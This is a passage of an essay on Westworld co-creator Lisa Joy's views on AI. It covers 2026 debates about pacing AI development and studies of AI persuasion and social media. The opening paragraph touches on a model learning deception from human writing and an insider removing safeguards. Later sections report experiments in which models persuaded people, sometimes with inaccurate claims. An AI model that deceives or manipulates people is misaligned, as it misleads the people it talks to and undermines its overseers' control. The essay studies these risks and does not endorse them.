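This objection weakens Joy's comparison with parents less than it weakens the revenge plot. A child can copy a parent's lie without resenting the parent, and a model could likewise learn deception from human writing without having suffered. Ford's part in the story also holds up well. He is an insider with full access who decides to remove the safeguards, and any company that controls a powerful AI system has to consider that somebody might do the same.

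Joy's remark about brakes needs some revision after the autumn of 2026. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should improve more slowly so that measures to prevent risks have time to keep up. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, he says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

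By then, Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's reasons. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, though Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

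The same day, leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This is much closer to the early boundaries Joy asked for in 2016, although it isn't early and is so far only a proposal.

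So inventors do sometimes slow down, but not by much. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

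Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This confidence is uncomfortably close to what Joy criticized in 2018, though Amodei at least treats control as something developers have to work for.

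## What did Joy say about AI in the real world?

Joy's main worry about real AI is that it will manipulate people, which it could do without rebelling or even being conscious. She put this most clearly in May 2018, when WBUR's interviewer asked whether the storyline about Delos taking its guests' data related to the news about Facebook. Two months earlier, newspapers had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom knew nothing about it. Joy said "the greatest danger that AI poses" was that an intelligence without a body would fool people into trusting it with their data, which they seem to think has no repercussions. This worried her more than humanlike robots fooling people, because she thought a bodiless intelligence could do "even more damage" than one with a physical form.

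She didn't say why, but it may be because a program, unlike a robot, can deal with millions of people at once. People may also be less wary of something they can't see. Evan Rachel Wood, who plays Dolores, told De Souza in *Cast of dystopian series Westworld takes to heart warning about AI* that she won't have Amazon's Alexa at home because she doesn't like things listening to her, though she does own a self-driving car. Most people are less careful, and the temptation has grown since 2018. Companies then had to infer users' worries from their clicks, but people now type their symptoms and marital problems straight into a chatbot.

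Joy's wording has the AI doing the fooling, which understates its owners' responsibility. Facebook the company wanted people's data because it sold advertising. In the same interview, Nolan put more of the blame on institutions. He called social media "a dress rehearsal for AI", pointed out that no government agency was responsible for monitoring AI, and said that on this evidence "we've just failed badly".

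### From the guests' hats to Rehoboam

The series had already begun to dramatize this danger when Joy described it. Opinio Juris' *International Law and Popular Culture Symposium* (2021) notes that the end of season two reveals that the park's true purpose is to collect data on its visitors, and that season three shows what the data is for. The guests' hats scan their brains while they play. The park is a good place to do this because the guests think nobody is watching and behave accordingly. A machine then reduces each guest to a program of about ten thousand lines, and Dolores reads some of these programs before she escapes.

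Joy contrasted humanlike robots with bodiless intelligence, but Delos uses both. The hosts attract guests, who pay a fortune for experiences such as shooting a convincing outlaw. The company can then study the guests' minds for weeks, which they would never have agreed to.

Rehoboam, the AI in season three, is closer to what Joy described. It is a huge spherical computer with no humanlike body. Its owner, Engerraund Serac, built it with his brother using data from a company called Incite. Rehoboam steers people by shaping the jobs and opportunities open to them. Dolores shows Caleb its prediction that he will kill himself in about a decade. Because of that prediction, nobody will invest in him or offer him a decent job, which makes the prediction more likely to come true.

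The way Rehoboam harms Caleb is probably the most realistic thing in the series. It doesn't lie to him or even contact him, and a much cruder system could do the same if enough employers trusted its scores. Dolores then sends everyone their own file, and riots break out. The episode includes the line "The right information at the right time is deadlier than any weapon", which Opinio Juris uses as an epigraph.

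In season four the hosts control people more directly, using a virus of Hale's that flies carry and a tower that broadcasts sounds to make infected people obey. Adults resist at first, while children are easier to control. Joy said in 2022 that the season was partly a metaphor for social media. According to the description of *Episode 49* of the podcast Script Apart, from the same year, she also drew parallels between the season's ending and humanity's real predicaments. The metaphor leaves out an important difference, though, because people open their phones voluntarily but don't choose to catch a virus from a fly.

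### Are people that simple?

In two interviews in June 2018, Joy explained why she worried about manipulation. At the games fair E3, according to The Verge, she doubted that humans "are as complex as we think we are". She said people were susceptible to psychological "hacks", and that it was easy to sort through masses of information in ways that let tribalism defeat "nuanced discourse". Later that month she told Winfield that humans "can be reduced to some rather elementary building blocks", and that people, when you consider their drives, may turn out to be simpler and "more manipulable" than they thought.

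Winfield's article appeared the day after the season two finale, in which a machine reaches much the same conclusion about the guests. Joy put it more carefully than the script does, with a "sometimes" and a "maybe", and she was talking about drives, not claiming that anyone could write out a whole person in ten thousand lines.

Rehoboam's detailed forecast of Caleb's life in the script looks far-fetched given the evidence. Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 research teams thousands of pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 American families. The teams had to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, such as their school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Even the best predictions were poor, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with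 a few variables. Better AI might predict more from the same data, but luck and unrecorded events presumably limit how much.

Joy can accept all of this, because people can be hard to predict and still easy to influence. An advertiser can know that an advert will make a few more people in a million buy a car without knowing which ones. But simple drives don't necessarily make people easy to manipulate. Hunger is about as simple as a drive can be, and it's very difficult to talk anyone out of it. So we need experiments to find out whether AI can manipulate people.

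### How well does AI persuade?

In March 2023 Joy told Pickard that while writing the series she had worried less about machines being hacked than about humans being hacked. To hack people, she said, "You just needed to understand humans' core drives" and play to them, as social media and targeted advertising already did. She said AI "doesn't even need to be that powerful" to affect civilizations and nation states.

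Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They randomly assigned 900 people to debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of a participant moving toward its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent. Without them, it was not significantly more persuasive than a person. This is good evidence for Joy's worry about data, since GPT-4 became more persuasive than a person when given half a dozen facts that most people would give to a website.

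A much larger study found otherwise. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalizing the arguments added less than one percentage point to their effect. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with apparent facts and evidence, but the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

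Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for one of the candidates. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advert. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points. These models, too, relied mostly on facts and evidence rather than psychological tricks.

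Joy was right that conversation with an AI can change people's minds, but probably wrong about the main reason. Her account of "core drives" suggests that an AI finds a person's weak spot and exploits it. In the larger experiments, the models mostly persuaded people by producing more arguments than anyone could check. That would be less sinister than exploiting a weakness if the arguments were true, but they were often false.

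Her remark about power holds up better. In the British experiments, persuasion training made a small open model, which almost anyone could run, about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o. It is unclear whether such a model could affect a nation state, because participants in these studies agreed to have a political conversation and were paid for it, while a campaign first has to get voters to listen.

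### Social media and young people

Joy made her strongest claim about manipulation in 2022, when she told De Souza that people had spent much of the pandemic at home on social media, and that "social media is an AI". She called it an algorithm that can "hack into our brains" and "fundamentally change our psychology, especially for younger kids". She wasn't against AI as a whole, and said in the same interview that it would bring great advances in prosthetic limbs.

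On social media, people talk to each other and an algorithm determines who sees what, so it's important to separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the people. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) tried to do this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US election, they replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarization didn't measurably change.

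A later experiment gives more support to what Joy said about tribalism in 2018. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) changed how often about 1,250 users of X saw posts hostile to the other party. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. An algorithm can therefore make people somewhat more tribal. "Hack" seems too strong a word for a two-point change, although a small effect on hundreds of millions of people could still matter.

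Researchers disagree more sharply about young people. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt and his supporters reply that averages across all technology hide larger harms to heavy users of social media, especially girls, while his critics argue that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time online.

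Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided that last problem in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook opened to American colleges one at a time from 2004, so the researchers could compare students who had it with similar students who didn't have it yet. Its arrival made students' mental health somewhat worse, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with their classmates. This supports Joy's conclusion but not her explanation, because Facebook in those years had no algorithm choosing what students saw.

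### "Much more like a documentary film"

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Two weeks later Joy gave a lecture titled "Designing the Future", on putting the science into science fiction (MIT Media Lab, *Invited Lecture*, 2022). By the following March she had greeted ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot on Twitter with "Welcome to Westworld!" She told Pickard that futurism no longer had much "fi" in it and was "just 'sci.'"

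Her best-known remark comes from her keynote interview at Series Mania the same month. She said *Westworld* was "science fiction when we started" and was now "much more like a documentary film". Her next sentence was about ChatGPT making "these issues" more relevant, and Screen Daily likewise reported her as talking about the issues the series explores. In *After ChatGPT, Westworld creator thinks her show looks “like a documentary”* (2023), the entertainment site Winter Is Coming quotes both remarks but took the first as a comment on how automated daily life had become. It also joked that a real park was only a matter of time.

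The comparison works much better for the parts of the series that Joy had singled out in 2018 than for the hosts. Millions of people were starting to confide in an AI that had no body, and most had little idea what would happen to what they told it. As a remark about the hosts, the comparison would be wrong, because nobody can build a robot that passes for a person face to face. Nolan had told WBUR that year that he didn't expect AI to develop as it does in *Westworld*, which he called "a flight of fancy, and a parable".

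### An accessory to imagination

Joy was far less alarmed about AI's effect on her own profession. According to Series Mania, she said in her masterclass at the festival that AI was not "a fundamental threat to human imagination" and could be an accessory to it but not a replacement. She described AI as "currently a collector of information" that could not "actively think" and therefore did "nothing inherently groundbreaking". The festival's article omits words from this second statement in two places, so she may have qualified it.

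In the same month, she told Pickard that superintelligence was about to permeate the world. This is consistent with her view that AI "currently" only collects information, since a technology can be limited now and overwhelming soon. It is harder to reconcile with her claim that AI can't replace human imagination, because she set no time limit on that claim and a superintelligence could presumably write a good television episode. She may have been using "superintelligence" loosely, for any very powerful AI. She may also think that imagination depends on something other than intelligence, such as having lived a life, but she didn't say so in the published quotations.

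Writers could still lose their jobs to AI that has no imagination, because a producer who wants a cheap, adequate script may not care whether it is groundbreaking. Pascal Rogard, who runs a French society for authors' rights, told a panel at the same festival that the danger was that producers would decide it was "easier to have software creating works than authors". He didn't think this had happened yet.

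The Writers Guild of America went on strike that May, with limits on AI among its main demands. Joy had said in her March keynote, according to Screen Daily, that she would stand by whatever the Guild decided, explaining that she could manage without work for a while, but that writers in America have no universal healthcare or social safety net to fall back on. The contract that ended the strike in September lets writers use AI if the company agrees, but forbids companies from requiring it. These terms are quite close to Joy's idea of AI as an accessory.

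Her claim that AI does nothing groundbreaking was a common view in 2023, but a mathematical result has since refuted it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that as points are added, the number of such pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Nobody had found this answer before, so the model can't have collected it from existing work.

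*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that, among the 300 most-discussed open problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than their share of human results over the past decade. So even if the model only searched for a counterexample here, which sounds more like diligence than originality, that wouldn't explain the rest of the year's results.

This creates a problem for Joy's reasoning as well as her conclusion. She said AI did nothing groundbreaking because it couldn't actively think. If groundbreaking work requires active thinking, then AI now thinks. Otherwise, AI can do groundbreaking work even if it can't think, and that inability wouldn't protect screenwriters.

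Mathematics may still be a special case. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and learn which ones work. No such check exists for a scene meant to make an audience cry. AI's success with Erdős's problem is therefore fairly weak evidence that it could have written Dolores.

### After 2023

Joy's published remarks about AI more or less end in 2023, although she has kept appearing in public. She spoke at a film festival in Mumbai that year, but the description of the session, later released as The Streaming Show's *What Can We Learn From The Hollywood TV Model?* (2024), mentions writers' rooms and the job of a showrunner, not AI. In May 2024 she joined a panel on the future of entertainment, and Milken Institute's announcement, *The Next Episode* (2024), includes AI among the topics. That October she gave a talk on how science and technology shape cultural narratives,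 listed as DOC's *A Conversation with Lisa Joy* (2024). She may well have discussed AI at both 2024 events, but neither listing reports what she said.

Joy's phrase "collector of information" described AI as it stood in March 2023, when ChatGPT was less than four months old. It would be unfair to treat it as her opinion of the models of 2026.
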